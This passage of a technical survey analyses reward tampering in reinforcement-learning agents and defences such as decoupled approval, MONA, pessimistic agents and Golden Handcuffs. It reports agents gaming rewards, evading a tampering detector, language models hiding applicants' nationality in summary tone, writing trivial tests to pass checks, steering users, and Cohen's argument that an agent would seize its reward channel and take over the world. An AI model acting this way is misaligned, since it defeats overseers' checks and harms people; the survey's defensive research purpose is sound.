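If the scores are always within $\varepsilon$ of the true expected return, MCVL's check is guaranteed to reject every experience that would lower the true return by more than $2\varepsilon$ and to accept every experience that would raise it by more than $2\varepsilon$.

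Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on four gridworlds and three simulated robots, with ten training runs for each. In one gridworld, a version of rocks and diamonds, a switch changed the observed reward for rocks from −1 to +10. A robot arm could earn 50 points by holding its tip in a small region for 15 consecutive steps, as though pressing a hidden button. The ordinary algorithms exploited such flaws, but MCVL performed about as well on the intended task as an agent trained on the true reward.

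MCVL first has to learn from experience that contains no tampering. Without such training, it did no better than the ordinary algorithm. In a box-moving gridworld, 300 training steps were enough for all ten runs to avoid the flaw. For the robots, Opryshko and colleagues used random movements, which were unlikely to trigger the false rewards. With the check, training the robots took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

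Much of the protection seems to come from the fixed standard rather than the check. Opryshko and colleagues also trained agents that accepted every experience but used a reward model frozen after the initial training. These agents matched the agent trained on the true reward in five of seven tasks. One exception was a gridworld in which a shortcut carried a penalty that the agent observed only when a supervisor was present. There, nine of ten runs did worse than the worst run trained on the true reward.

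The other exception was a gridworld about watering tomatoes, in which a bucket makes every tile look like a watered tomato. The comparison is unfair because MCVL itself succeeded there only when Opryshko and colleagues gave it a transition model that tracked the real tomatoes. This fits the theory, since scoring with the current function doesn't help if the simulated future contains the false observations.

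The method also shares a weakness with the TI-considering agent, because both use the agent's current values to judge possible changes to those values. Opryshko and colleagues warn that a poorly calibrated initial model can entrench bad preferences. If the designers corrected a wrong reward during training, the check might reject the experiences containing the corrected reward.

None of their experiments used a risk-averse objective. The check compares average scores, and a risk-averse version would need two changes. First, the agent would need a model of the whole distribution of rewards, because the current reward model learns by regression and predicts only the average reward for each state and action. If honest work gave a reward of 100 or 20 with equal probability from the same state, the model would predict 60, and a risk-averse agent would treat the work as free of risk. Second, the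 agent would need more trial runs, since the worst 10% of 20 runs is only two runs.

Even with both changes, a risk-averse check could accept behaviour that the present average-based check rejects. Suppose that, by the current standard, holding down a reward button scores a steady 55, like the jammed signal in the earlier example, while honest work scores 100 or 20. An average-based check rejects the experience that leads to the button, but a square-root check accepts it. Opryshko and colleagues found a similar problem even with averages when their trial runs were too short. An agent that stayed in one place and exploited the flaw scored higher than an honest agent that first had to cross several low-reward states. Longer trial runs solved that problem, but a square-root check would still rate the steady 55 above honest work.

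## Decoupled feedback

Decoupled feedback changes what an agent learns from, whereas current-reward-function optimisation changes how it scores its plans. The agent judges an action or state by feedback that the same action or state could not have corrupted. Everitt and colleagues also call this "feedback on hypotheticals". Decoupled feedback covers two methods, which rest on different assumptions.

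### Learning a state's reward from other states

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) models the problem as a corrupt-reward Markov decision process. Each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1, and a corruption function $C_s$ turns it into the observed reward, $\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward, so the corruption function for the shower returns 1 whatever the true reward is.

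No agent can solve this problem without some limit on the corruption. For any world, there is a second one in which each true reward is replaced by 1 minus its value and the corruption function undoes the change. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it cannot tell them apart, but a policy that does well in one does badly in the other. If every reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case loss of any policy is therefore at least half that of the worst policy.

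Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that some states are safe and that at most $q$ of the others are corrupt. In ordinary RL, the agent learns the shower's reward only by standing in the shower, but in decoupled RL it can also learn about that reward from other states. If more than $2q$ states provide information about the shower's reward, at most $q$ of them are wrong, so the majority is right. With $q = 2$, five states are enough, while four could split evenly.

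Once a risk-averse agent has learned the true reward, a steady false signal has no special appeal, because the agent values the shower only at its true reward. But the limit of $q$ has to hold whatever the agent does, and an agent that can also corrupt the states that report on the shower may violate that limit.

### Judging one action while taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) separates the action the agent takes from the action it gets feedback on. In each state $s$, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out the first, $a$, and asks a supervisor to judge the second, $k$. The supervisor's approval, $\delta(s,k)$, already accounts for long-term consequences, so the agent only has to maximize approval one step at a time.

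The action taken leads to a new state $s'$, which may corrupt the feedback. The agent observes

$$\tilde d = \delta(s,k) + c_{s'},$$

where $c_{s'}$ is the corruption. It then makes the judged action more likely in proportion to this score, by adding a multiple of $\tilde d\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$ to the parameters $\theta$ of its policy $\pi_\theta$. Because $a$ and $k$ are independent given the state, the average update splits into two parts:

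$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big].$$

The last factor is zero because it is the gradient of the sum of all the action probabilities, which is always 1. The remaining term is the update the agent would make if nobody could corrupt the feedback.

For example, suppose the supervisor gives working an approval of 60 and tampering 0, while tampering adds 100 to the score. An agent that gets feedback on the action it takes sees 60 for working and 100 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. Now suppose the agent gets feedback on a separately chosen action instead, and tampers half the time. Half of all scores then include an extra 100, whichever action they are for. Working averages 110 and tampering 50, so working still scores 60 higher.

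An agent could get similar protection by describing each action to a supervisor and waiting for a score before acting, but decoupled approval lets the supervisor answer after the agent has acted.

### What the proof assumes

The proof requires accurate approval from a supervisor who understands the environment well enough to foresee consequences. It also assumes that corruption adds the same amount to every judgment in a given state, which Uesato and colleagues think is too strong an assumption for many real settings. The assumption fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the feedback only for judgments of themselves. If tampering in the example added 100 only when the supervisor was judging tampering, its average bonus would be 100 times the probability that the agent tampers. Working would still score higher if that probability was below 60%. This fits their suggestion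 that some protection may remain if such actions are rare.

The assumption allows lasting corruption, because the offset depends on the state and lasting damage is part of later states. If tampering adds 100 to every later score, every action judged on a later step gets the same 100, which again cancels. The tampering action also gets no credit for those later scores, because the agent maximizes approval one step at a time.

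Independence is also easy to lose by accident. Uesato and colleagues built a second version on Q-learning. The policy changes during training, and while it favours tampering, the agent both takes and judges that action more often. Judgments of tampering therefore tend to coincide with corrupted feedback, even though neither causes the other. A correction fixes this by making updates smaller for actions the agent judges often. In a test with two actions, the corrected version favoured the right action on more than 80% of steps in 98 of 100 runs. Only 15 runs did so without the correction, and none did without decoupling.

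### A concave function of the feedback

There appears to be no published version of this derivation for a risk-averse agent, so the results here and for CVaR below are new calculations. Suppose the agent applies a concave utility function $u$ to each observed score before it updates its policy. Averaging over the action taken gives a new function,

$$\bar u(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[u(x + c_{s'})\big],$$

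and the average update becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\bar u(\delta(s,k))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big].$$

The judged action still gets all the credit, so a tampering action gets none for corrupting the score. If $u$ is increasing, so is $\bar u$, and an action with a higher approval still ranks above one with a lower approval when both approvals are certain.

But the corruption no longer cancels. It moves every judgment to a different part of the utility curve, which may be almost flat there. The table shows how much of the original utility difference between approvals of 100 and 20 remains when corruption adds a fixed amount to every score.

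| Amount added | Risk-neutral | Square-root utility | CARA, $\alpha = 0.01$ | Utility capped at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 100% | 58% | 37% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 22% | 0.005% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 7% | Practically 0% | 0% |

With a capped utility function, an extra 100 is enough to bring both actions to the cap, so the agent learns nothing. With CARA, the difference between the actions never reaches zero, but it soon becomes too small to detect among the random variation in the updates.

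Tampering that flattens feedback, so that different actions are judged the same, gives the agent no reason to start tampering, but it also weakens the training that would make it stop. If the agent tampers only half the time and the damage doesn't last, at least half of the difference in feedback between actions remains. Lasting corruption is worse because it can flatten every later judgment in an episode.

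In the earlier example, an agent with square-root utility preferred a signal fixed at 55 to honest work that returned 100 or 20. Under decoupled approval, the agent gains nothing by jamming the signal, because every judged action gets the same 55. It learns nothing from the jammed steps but continues to learn from the others. Uesato and colleagues note that learning becomes impossible if the feedback is always constant.

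Some preference for certainty remains, however. Suppose the supervisors disagree about one action, which scores 100 or 20 with equal probability, but all give another action 55. Risk-neutral training favours the disputed action, which averages 60, while square-root training favours the sure 55. The agent doesn't tamper in either case, but square-root training can teach it to choose actions its supervisors score predictably over actions they would rate higher on average.

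This is an aversion to disagreement among supervisors, and it need not make the agent avoid risky outcomes. If every supervisor scores a gamble at its average value, the feedback contains no noise and the agent treats the gamble as safe. Averaging scores before applying the utility function also helps. With two independent scores for the disputed action, its certainty equivalent rises from 52.4 to 56.1, just enough to beat 55.

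Corruption can also change this preference, because an offset acts like reward the agent has already collected. As before, the square-root agent switches to the riskier option once the offset exceeds 25, while a CARA agent never switches.

### CVaR over a whole episode

To apply CVaR to the total feedback in an episode, the agent can use the threshold formula given earlier. It credits every action judged during the episode with

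$$-\tfrac{1}{\tau}\max(0,\; b - \tilde G),$$

where $\tilde G$ is the total observed feedback and $b$ is the threshold.

If the policy cannot condition on how much feedback the agent has received, tampering again earns no credit. Later states depend only on the actions taken, so the judged action changes the total only through its own approval. But corruption affects which episodes the agent learns from. If tampering adds 1,000 to the total in half the episodes, the worst 10% contains only untampered ones, and the agent learns nothing from the steps that follow tampering. If corruption adds 1,000 to every episode's total, the best threshold rises by 1,000 and nothing else changes. But if the threshold is not raised, every total may exceed it, which would stop learning.

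However, an agent that maximizes CVaR over a whole run generally needs to track its total, which breaks the independence. Suppose that on the second of two steps, the agent tampers if its total so far is below 10, which adds 100, and works otherwise. The action judged on that step always gets 20. If the action judged on the first step gets 0, the agent tampers and finishes with 120. If it gets 20, the agent works and finishes with 40. For an agent that considers the worst 75% of episodes and judges the two possible first actions equally often, the best threshold is 120. The action with the lower approval therefore gets more credit, because its low score leads to tampering later.

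The tampering on the last step still earns no credit of its own, so training may eventually remove it. Until then, it distorts what the agent learns about earlier steps. Designers can avoid this by hiding the running total from the policy, but the agent may then fail to find the policy with the best CVaR. A whole-episode objective is also a poor fit for approval, since each approval already includes long-term consequences and summing the approvals counts some of those consequences more than once.

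### The REALab experiments

Uesato and colleagues tested decoupled approval in REALab, a simulated 3D world described by Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020). In most simulators, the agent cannot tamper with the channel that delivers its reward. REALab stores the feedback as the distance between two blocks on the floor, which the agent can push, carry or throw. Moving one block corrupts the next score, while moving the other corrupts every later score.

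In the main task, small apples were worth 1 each. A large apple worth 10 lay behind a door, which the agent opened by standing on a sensor. Taking the large apple ended the episode. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampered with if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. Their supervisor, a neural network trained with secure rewards, was not designed to discourage tampering.

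| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard RL with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard RL with a secure reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |

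The agent with the secure channel had nothing to gain from touching the blocks, so its 6% rate is a baseline for accidental contact. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that baseline.

Approval feedback and one-step optimisation produced much of the improvement over standard RL, even without decoupling. Agents judged on the action they took did not seek out the blocks, but they tampered when collecting apples brought them close enough. Decoupling removed most of this opportunistic tampering.

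The penalty failed because the agent learned to evade the detector. Uesato and colleagues found that the detector caught every tampered episode when the agent had not trained against it. The agent that had trained against it learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The results are averages over only two training runs per agent. In a second task, whose supervisor did penalize tampering, all the approval agents tampered in at most 3% of episodes, so decoupling had little to improve. A broader test used 1,000 small random environments with large corruptions. Decoupled approval reached 80% of the supervisor's true return in all of them, while ordinary approval did so in 35%.

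None of these agents was risk-averse, and a single network supervised them rather than a panel of people who could disagree. The experiments support the original derivation but do not test the effects of a concave function. They do suggest that large offsets are realistic, since tampering raised the returns that the standard agent observed roughly 300-fold.

### Approval with a short planning horizon

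Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, take a related approach called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The agent chooses each action to maximize

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. Training never passes later rewards back to earlier actions, so any planning ahead has to come from the overseer.

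Unlike decoupled approval, MONA bases feedback on the action the agent takes. It removes the incentive for tampering that takes several steps to set up, but the agent can still gain from an action that tampers with its own approval. Farquhar and colleagues use the path rule for causal influence diagrams to prove that a MONA agent can have an incentive to control its present reward and approval, but has none to control later states or rewards.

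The proof also holds for a risk-averse agent that applies its objective to the score for a single step, because later rewards still cannot affect its utility. Within a step, if approval for honest work follows the actual outcome, a square-root agent could still prefer an action that fixes its own approval at 55, just as it preferred the jammed signal. If the overseer instead gave honest work its average value of 60 every time, the agent would prefer to work, so risk aversion would no longer add an incentive to tamper in this example.

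Farquhar and colleagues tested sensor tampering in a grid world called Camera Dropbox. On a 4-by-4 grid, the agent gets 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The designers want one box in the hole, but the agent can push a box in front of the camera and then score with both. Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on how valuable each state was to an agent that did the task as intended, and in some tests they added random noise.

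With a one-step horizon and accurate approval, the agent delivered one box and left the camera alone. With a longer horizon, it learned to block the camera. Noisier approval made the one-step agent less competent, so it needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without tampering. MONA also trained an agent that always blocked the camera at first to stop doing so.

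*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the data released for the neural-network version. Ordinary RL exploited the camera in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. MONA never exploited it and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

Two tests with language models gave similar results. In the first, the model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary RL taught it to write the same trivial test ten times, along with code that passed the test without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA earned less observed reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. In the second, the model summarized loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided on each application from its summary alone. Ordinary RL taught it to encode the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary, but MONA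 did not.

The protection works only if actual outcomes don't influence the approval. Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen copy of the model finish each loan decision and used the result as approval. The agent again learned to signal nationality, this time to the frozen copy.

MONA also usually earns less reward than ordinary RL, because the agent doesn't learn good strategies whose value the overseer cannot foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, a winning move by the Go program AlphaGo that first looked like a blunder to top players. With ideal approval, MONA can still find the best policy, and if the approval comes from an expert's expected results, it does at least as well as the expert. The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, because they thought designers could probably still detect and correct those systems' reward hacking.

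The loss in performance may be larger when the overseer is a trained model. Heath replaced the ideal approval with classifiers that predicted whether an action would lead to intended or exploitative behaviour. The best run never exploited the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes the poor result to too little training, as the run had only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that rarely completes the task has had little chance to learn how to cheat at it, so the absence of tampering is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

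## Risk aversion about what the reward means

So far, honest work has been the risky choice and tampering the safe one. This may be reversed for an agent that has to work out what its reward stands for, because tampering then helps it only if one particular explanation of the rewards it has seen is correct. The calculations in this section are new unless a source is cited.

### The number on the box

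In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument of Cohen et al. (2022) with a thought experiment. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that is an accurate measure of how good the world is. A camera films the box, software reads the number, and the agent receives it as its reward.

The agent can explain its past rewards with two models. In what Cohen calls the distal model, the reward equals the number on the box. In the proximal model, it equals the number the camera sees. These numbers have always matched, so both models fit the past rewards equally well. The agent could test the models by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward would match the number on the paper, which would refute the distal model. No experiment can refute the proximal model, because the agent's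 reward is always whatever number comes through the camera. Specifying the goal better would not help, since the number on the box is already assumed to be correct.

Six assumptions lead from this ambiguity to an agent that takes over its reward channel:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would. A player who faces one unfamiliar video game after another has to do this to score well.
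2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information, so it runs a cheap test when the answer matters.
3. It does not start with a strong bias towards the distal model. A chess program probably would, because "winning brings reward" is much simpler than a theory about a computer on Earth that evaluates chess games.
4. Testing costs little compared with the reward at stake.
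5. Some of the actions open to the agent would give it lasting control of the channel. Cohen thinks this would require taking over the world.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable opponent at any game it is possible to win. Here the opponents are the people who want to stop it.

The first four assumptions imply that the agent will test the models and settle on the proximal one. The last two imply that people cannot stop it from acting on the result. Cohen adds that such an agent would never stop improving its security. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes the outcome as a contest for energy that leaves people none for growing food. In the same article, Cohen asks whether researchers can design advanced agents that avoid the paper's assumptions, and risk aversion is one attempt to do so.

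### How sure an agent must be

An agent's attitude to risk matters most when it decides whether to test tampering. Suppose 100 steps remain, and honest work earns 0.6 per step for certain. Tampering earns 1 per step if the proximal model is right and nothing if the distal model is right. If a test fails, the agent loses only 0.6 if it can return to work after one step, but it loses everything it would have earned from honest work if its operators respond by switching it off. The table shows how probable the proximal model must be before the agent tries tampering.

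| Agent | Failure costs one step | Failure costs all future reward |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 1.5% | 60% |
| Square-root utility | 1.7% | 77% |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 90.1% | 96% |

Honest work carries no risk in this example, so risk aversion always discourages tampering. But square-root utility makes almost no difference when the agent gives up little to run the test. The CVaR agent is far more cautious, as it was earlier about unreliable tampering.

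How sure the agent must be also depends on the length of the run. With only one step left, even the risk-neutral agent would have to be 60% sure. This is why Cohen regards agents that care only about the next few rewards as likely exceptions to his fourth assumption.

### Objections to the assumptions

One objection is that trained agents do not seek reward at all. The interviewer cites Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* and compares training to dog breeding. A breeder selects the dogs that perform best, but the dogs never learn that anyone is selecting them.

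Cohen replies that an agent that has to learn new tasks as it works must treat some observation, such as the score in an unfamiliar game or a user's praise, as evidence about its goal. The agent can tamper with that observation, whether or not anyone calls it reward. He accepts that a program trained for one narrow task, such as chess, might simply try to win, which in his terms means the third assumption fails. His argument is therefore stronger for general-purpose agents than for specialized ones.

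Evolution seems to offer a counterexample, since it selected people for leaving descendants and few people make that their aim. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and can test a trait only in lives that people have lived. A training algorithm can also use a learned model of the world to simulate situations that have never happened, so he expects it to eliminate policies that neglect reward much faster. He offers no experiment to support this forecast about future algorithms.

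Designers could also show the agent examples of tampering during training and press a button to mark them as invalid. These examples would still fit a slightly more complicated proximal model, in which the reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. Cohen thinks that enough such measures might make the proximal model too complicated for the agent to give it much weight, and he would like researchers to test this.

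### Planning for the worst plausible model

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that guards against the possibility that its preferred explanation is wrong. It assigns a probability to each of many models of the world and updates these probabilities as it learns. At each step it ranks the models from most to least probable and takes them in order until their combined probability exceeds a setting $\beta$ between 0 and 1. It then chooses the policy $\pi$ with the best worst case among these models:

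$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^{\beta}} V_{\nu}^{\pi}.$$

Here $\mathcal{M}^{\beta}$ is the set of models the agent has selected, and $V_{\nu}^{\pi}$ is the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$ if model $\nu$ is right. A higher $\beta$ adds less probable models to the set and makes the agent more pessimistic.

Cohen gives an informal example in a forum post with the same title as the paper (michaelcohen, 2020). An agent on a computer in Oxford might think that its reward depends either on how satisfied its operators are or on which keys are pressed on a certain keyboard. The agent should take over the keyboard if the keyboard model is right, but doing so would upset the operators and earn little if the satisfaction model is right. As long as the agent considers both models, it values the takeover at no more than the reward the satisfaction model predicts.

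Suppose the agent gives the keyboard model a probability of 90% and the satisfaction model 10%. Both predict a reward of 0.6 per step for honest work. For a takeover, the keyboard model predicts 1 and the satisfaction model 0.05. A risk-neutral agent values the takeover at 0.905 and tampers. With $\beta = 0.95$, the pessimistic agent considers both models, values the takeover at the lower prediction of 0.05 and works honestly. With $\beta = 0.8$, it considers only the keyboard model and tampers. The agent considers the satisfaction model as long as the probabilities of the more probable models add up to no more than $\beta$.

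This agent is averse to uncertainty about which model is right, but it is risk-neutral about chance within each model. In the earlier example, it prefers honest work, which averages 60, to jamming the signal for a sure 55, as long as every plausible model gives the same odds. Ordinary noise therefore gives a pessimistic agent no extra incentive to tamper.

The result changes if the models' predictions for honest work differ. Suppose one plausible model predicts that work will always return 20 and another that it will always return 100, while both predict 55 for the jammed signal. The pessimistic agent now jams the signal, because its worst case is 20 for work and 55 for jamming. Pessimism prevents tampering only when the worst plausible result of tampering is lower than that of work.

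### The mentor

Cohen and Hutter add a mentor, who could be a person, to show the agent what ordinary actions do. This should reduce disagreement about honest work, because the plausible models should make similar predictions about such actions after enough demonstrations.

To decide whether to let the mentor choose the next action, the agent samples a world model and a mentor model according to their probabilities and calculates the reward the mentor would get. It defers if that reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every policy has a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of deferring approaches zero.

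The agent can outperform the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0.5. The agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event $E$, consider a model that matches the real world until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Nothing in the agent's experience can count against this model, so its probability remains a fixed fraction $c_E$ of the probability of the true model. If the agent's set includes it, causing $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore chooses something else or defers to the mentor. The probability that the agent is never the first to cause $E$ is at least

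$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)},$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the initial probability of the true model. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it, provided that it is simple enough for the agent's models to detect. Seizing the reward channel for the first time could be such an event.

The required pessimism can be extreme. If $c_E\,w(\mu)$ is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires $\beta$ to be within $10^{-8}$ of 1. Letting the mentor act for a while first can help by raising the probability of the true model. In michaelcohen's post, Cohen expects a much lower $\beta$ to be enough to keep the agent away from the keyboard. But his argument is informal, and Cohen and Hutter do not claim to have settled whether pessimism prevents wireheading.

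### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, use an imagined loss instead of searching for a worst case. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it considers rewards as low as $-L$ possible, for some large $L$. Once the agent has learned to expect good rewards, it has little to gain from trying a new scheme and, as far as it knows, could lose a great deal.

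Apart from its handovers to mentors, the agent simply maximizes expected reward, so it is risk-neutral in the usual sense, and its caution comes from its beliefs. If a plan carries a probability $q$ of permanent reward $-L$, its value is at most

$$1-(L+1)q.$$

Suppose $L = 999$ and honest work is worth a safe 0.6. The agent then prefers tampering that would otherwise yield 1 only if $q$ is below 0.04%. As with the pessimistic agent, ordinary noise in honest rewards gives this agent no extra incentive to jam its signal.

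The agent is suspicious of new situations because of its prior, the beliefs it starts with. The prior gives some probability to every environment that a computer program could generate, and more to environments with shorter programs. For any simple event that has never happened, a fairly short program can generate an environment where the event triggers $-L$ forever, and past experience cannot rule that environment out.

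The agent hands the next step to a mentor if the value of its best plan falls to $-1$ or below. It also hands over control at random, with probability $t^{-1/3}$ at step $t$, to learn from what the mentors do. These random handovers become rarer but longer over time.

The capability theorem guarantees that the agent learns to do about as well as its best mentor. In a run of $T$ steps, the number of steps on which the agent falls noticeably short grows slightly faster than $T^{2/3}$. For a million steps, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000, but the exact bound also contains large constants.

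The safety theorem guarantees that the agent will not be the first to cause an event $E$ if

$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C},$$

where $K(E)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that can recognize the event, and $C$ is a constant. Each additional bit doubles the loss that the agent must imagine. The proof gives a tighter bound than the one Cohen and Hutter found, because it does not depend on how complicated the environment is.

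Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge several limits. No computer can run the agent exactly. The agent avoids harmless new things as well as dangerous ones, so it may never achieve an outcome that requires more skill than any mentor has. The guarantee depends on the mentors never causing the bad event themselves. The agent might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who takes control of the original could be unable to stop the successor.

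### When the reward function itself is uncertain

In an earlier technique, inverse reward design, the agent treats the reward function its designers wrote as evidence of what they wanted in the situations they had in mind. Rohin Shah, commenting on michaelcohen's post, gives the example of an agent that meets a lava tile it never saw in training. The technique makes the agent uncertain about the tile's reward, but the expected reward is still 0, so the agent has no reason to avoid the lava unless its planning is also risk-averse. If the tile is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 and crossing it saves 1 unit of effort, a risk-neutral agent crosses, while an agent that plans for the worst goes around.

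Agents that learn an unknown reward function as they work can also tamper by steering what they learn towards a goal that is easier to satisfy. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, a chess agent uses its reward as evidence about which of two utility functions is correct. Both score a neutral position as 0. The correct function, to which the agent gives a probability of 2/3, scores a loss as −1, while the other scores it as 1. The agent can alter its reward signal, and its best plan is to lose on purpose with the signal stuck at 1. Only the wrong function scores a loss as 1, so the agent becomes certain that this function is correct and that it has done well.

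The proposed remedy allows an action only if the rewards the agent expects to observe match the rewards its beliefs about the utility functions predict. If an action fixes the signal at 1, the agent expects to observe 1 for certain, but its beliefs give a loss only a 1/3 chance of scoring 1, so the rule forbids the action. Losing then has an expected utility of $\tfrac{2}{3}(-1)+\tfrac{1}{3}(1) = -\tfrac{1}{3}$, so the agent tries not to lose. The designers don't have to list the actions that count as wireheading.

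In a toy test with 20 states, an ordinary RL agent always chose a state that falsely gave the maximum reward. Under most settings, the constrained agent could choose only states with an undistorted reward signal. The theory covers only one action followed by one reward, and it requires two sets of beliefs that agree whenever the signal is undistorted. How to build such beliefs reliably is an open question.

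The rule should also work for risk-averse agents, because it fixes the probability of every possible reward, not only the average. An agent therefore gains nothing by falsifying the signal, regardless of its attitude to risk. This assumes that the utility functions depend on the world but not on the state of the signal.

### Steering that tempts only cautious agents

Without such a rule, risk aversion can be an agent's only reason to steer its user's decision. Suppose an agent has finished some work, and its user has yet to choose between two standards that would score it 10 or 6. If the agent asks a neutral question, each answer is equally likely, so the expected score is 8. A risk-averse agent may instead prefer to talk the user into a compromise standard that scores the work at 7.9.

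| Agent | Value of asking honestly | Value of steering | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 8 | 7.9 | Ask honestly |
| CARA, $\alpha = 0.01$ | 7.98 | 7.9 | Ask honestly |
| Square-root utility | 7.87 | 7.9 | Steer |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 6 | 7.9 | Steer |

The difference is small for the square-root agent, which would not steer for less than 7.87. The CVaR agent would accept any compromise that scored above 6.

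*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) distinguishes two levels of protection against this kind of manipulation. If a learning process is uninfluenceable, the agent cannot manipulate it at all, and learning resembles ordinary updating on evidence. Unriggability, the weaker level, prevents the agent from changing the average of the reward functions it might learn. In one example of rigging, an algorithm that is supposed to ask a user for a secret password has an incentive to reveal it, because its reward depends on the user entering it correctly.

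Unriggability may not be enough to remove a risk-averse agent's incentive to steer. If the work scored exactly 8 under the compromise standard, steering would leave the average score unchanged but remove the uncertainty. The risk-neutral agent would be indifferent, but the three risk-averse agents would all prefer to steer. Removing their incentive requires a process that they cannot influence.

Researchers have proposed two ways to build one. In direct learning, the agent tries to satisfy the intended reward function, which it treats as fixed but unknown, and uses the user's answers only as evidence about it. Talking the user into a compromise would not change what the work is worth, so the square-root agent would value it at 7.87 either way, provided it takes the square root of the reward under each possible standard before averaging. If it averaged first, it would again have a reason to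 avoid finding out which standard is right, like the agent that blocked its sensor.

The alternative is for the agent to follow a counterfactual reward function, the one it would have learned if it had behaved in some fixed, harmless way, such as asking the neutral question. Its actual actions can't change what the user would have answered in that case, so no agent gains from steering.

Both designs leave the agent with a reason to learn sooner which standard applies. If it learned of the stricter standard before it finished, it might raise the lower score from 6 to 8. The average would rise to 9, and the square-root agent's valuation to 8.97. The agent might press the user for an early answer, but it would want that answer to be accurate. This is much safer than wanting a particular answer, although an agent that badly wanted information could still pester the user.

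Each design also needs something hard to supply. In direct learning, the designers must specify how feedback relates to the intended reward. With a counterfactual function, the agent needs a good model of how the user would have responded to behaviour that never happened. If the agent has to infer the relation between feedback and goal itself, the original ambiguity returns. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen points out that an agent that infers goals from recordings of human behaviour could conclude that people acted to get human-like actions recorded on its machine. It might then take over the machine to ensure that such recordings continue.

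### The costs of caution

Cautious agents may defer too much. Cohen writes in his post that he does not know how useful his agent would be at a level of pessimism that people could trust. A very pessimistic agent takes so many models seriously that some of them predict disaster for almost any action, and it may never learn to do much better than its mentor. Shah makes the same point about the whole approach, that it is unclear whether a method with no information about which outcomes are good or bad can rule out every catastrophe and still be useful enough to replace other techniques.

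For Golden Handcuffs, it is possible to estimate how much deference the theory allows. If real rewards are never negative, the expected number of safety handovers is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $w_\mu$ the initial probability of the true environment. With $L = 1{,}000$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $w_\mu = 2^{-100}$, this comes to about 6.9 million steps. The actual number could be much lower, but the bound doubles whenever $L$ does. Even without the unknown constant, guarding against an event that takes 50 bits to describe would require an $L$ of about $10^{15}$.

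The protection also depends on which models the agent considers. If these don't include the satisfaction model, no value of $\beta$ will keep the agent away from the keyboard. The theoretical agents avoid this problem by considering an enormous range of models, which also makes them impractical. Cohen points to RAMBO, a method by Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, as a practical version of pessimism. RAMBO trains one neural network to find a policy that earns high reward, and another to find a model of the environment that fits past data but makes that policy do badly. He thinks it plausible that a scaled-up version could be both safe and superhuman. But the method can guard only against dangers that the second network can represent, and the theorems do not cover it.

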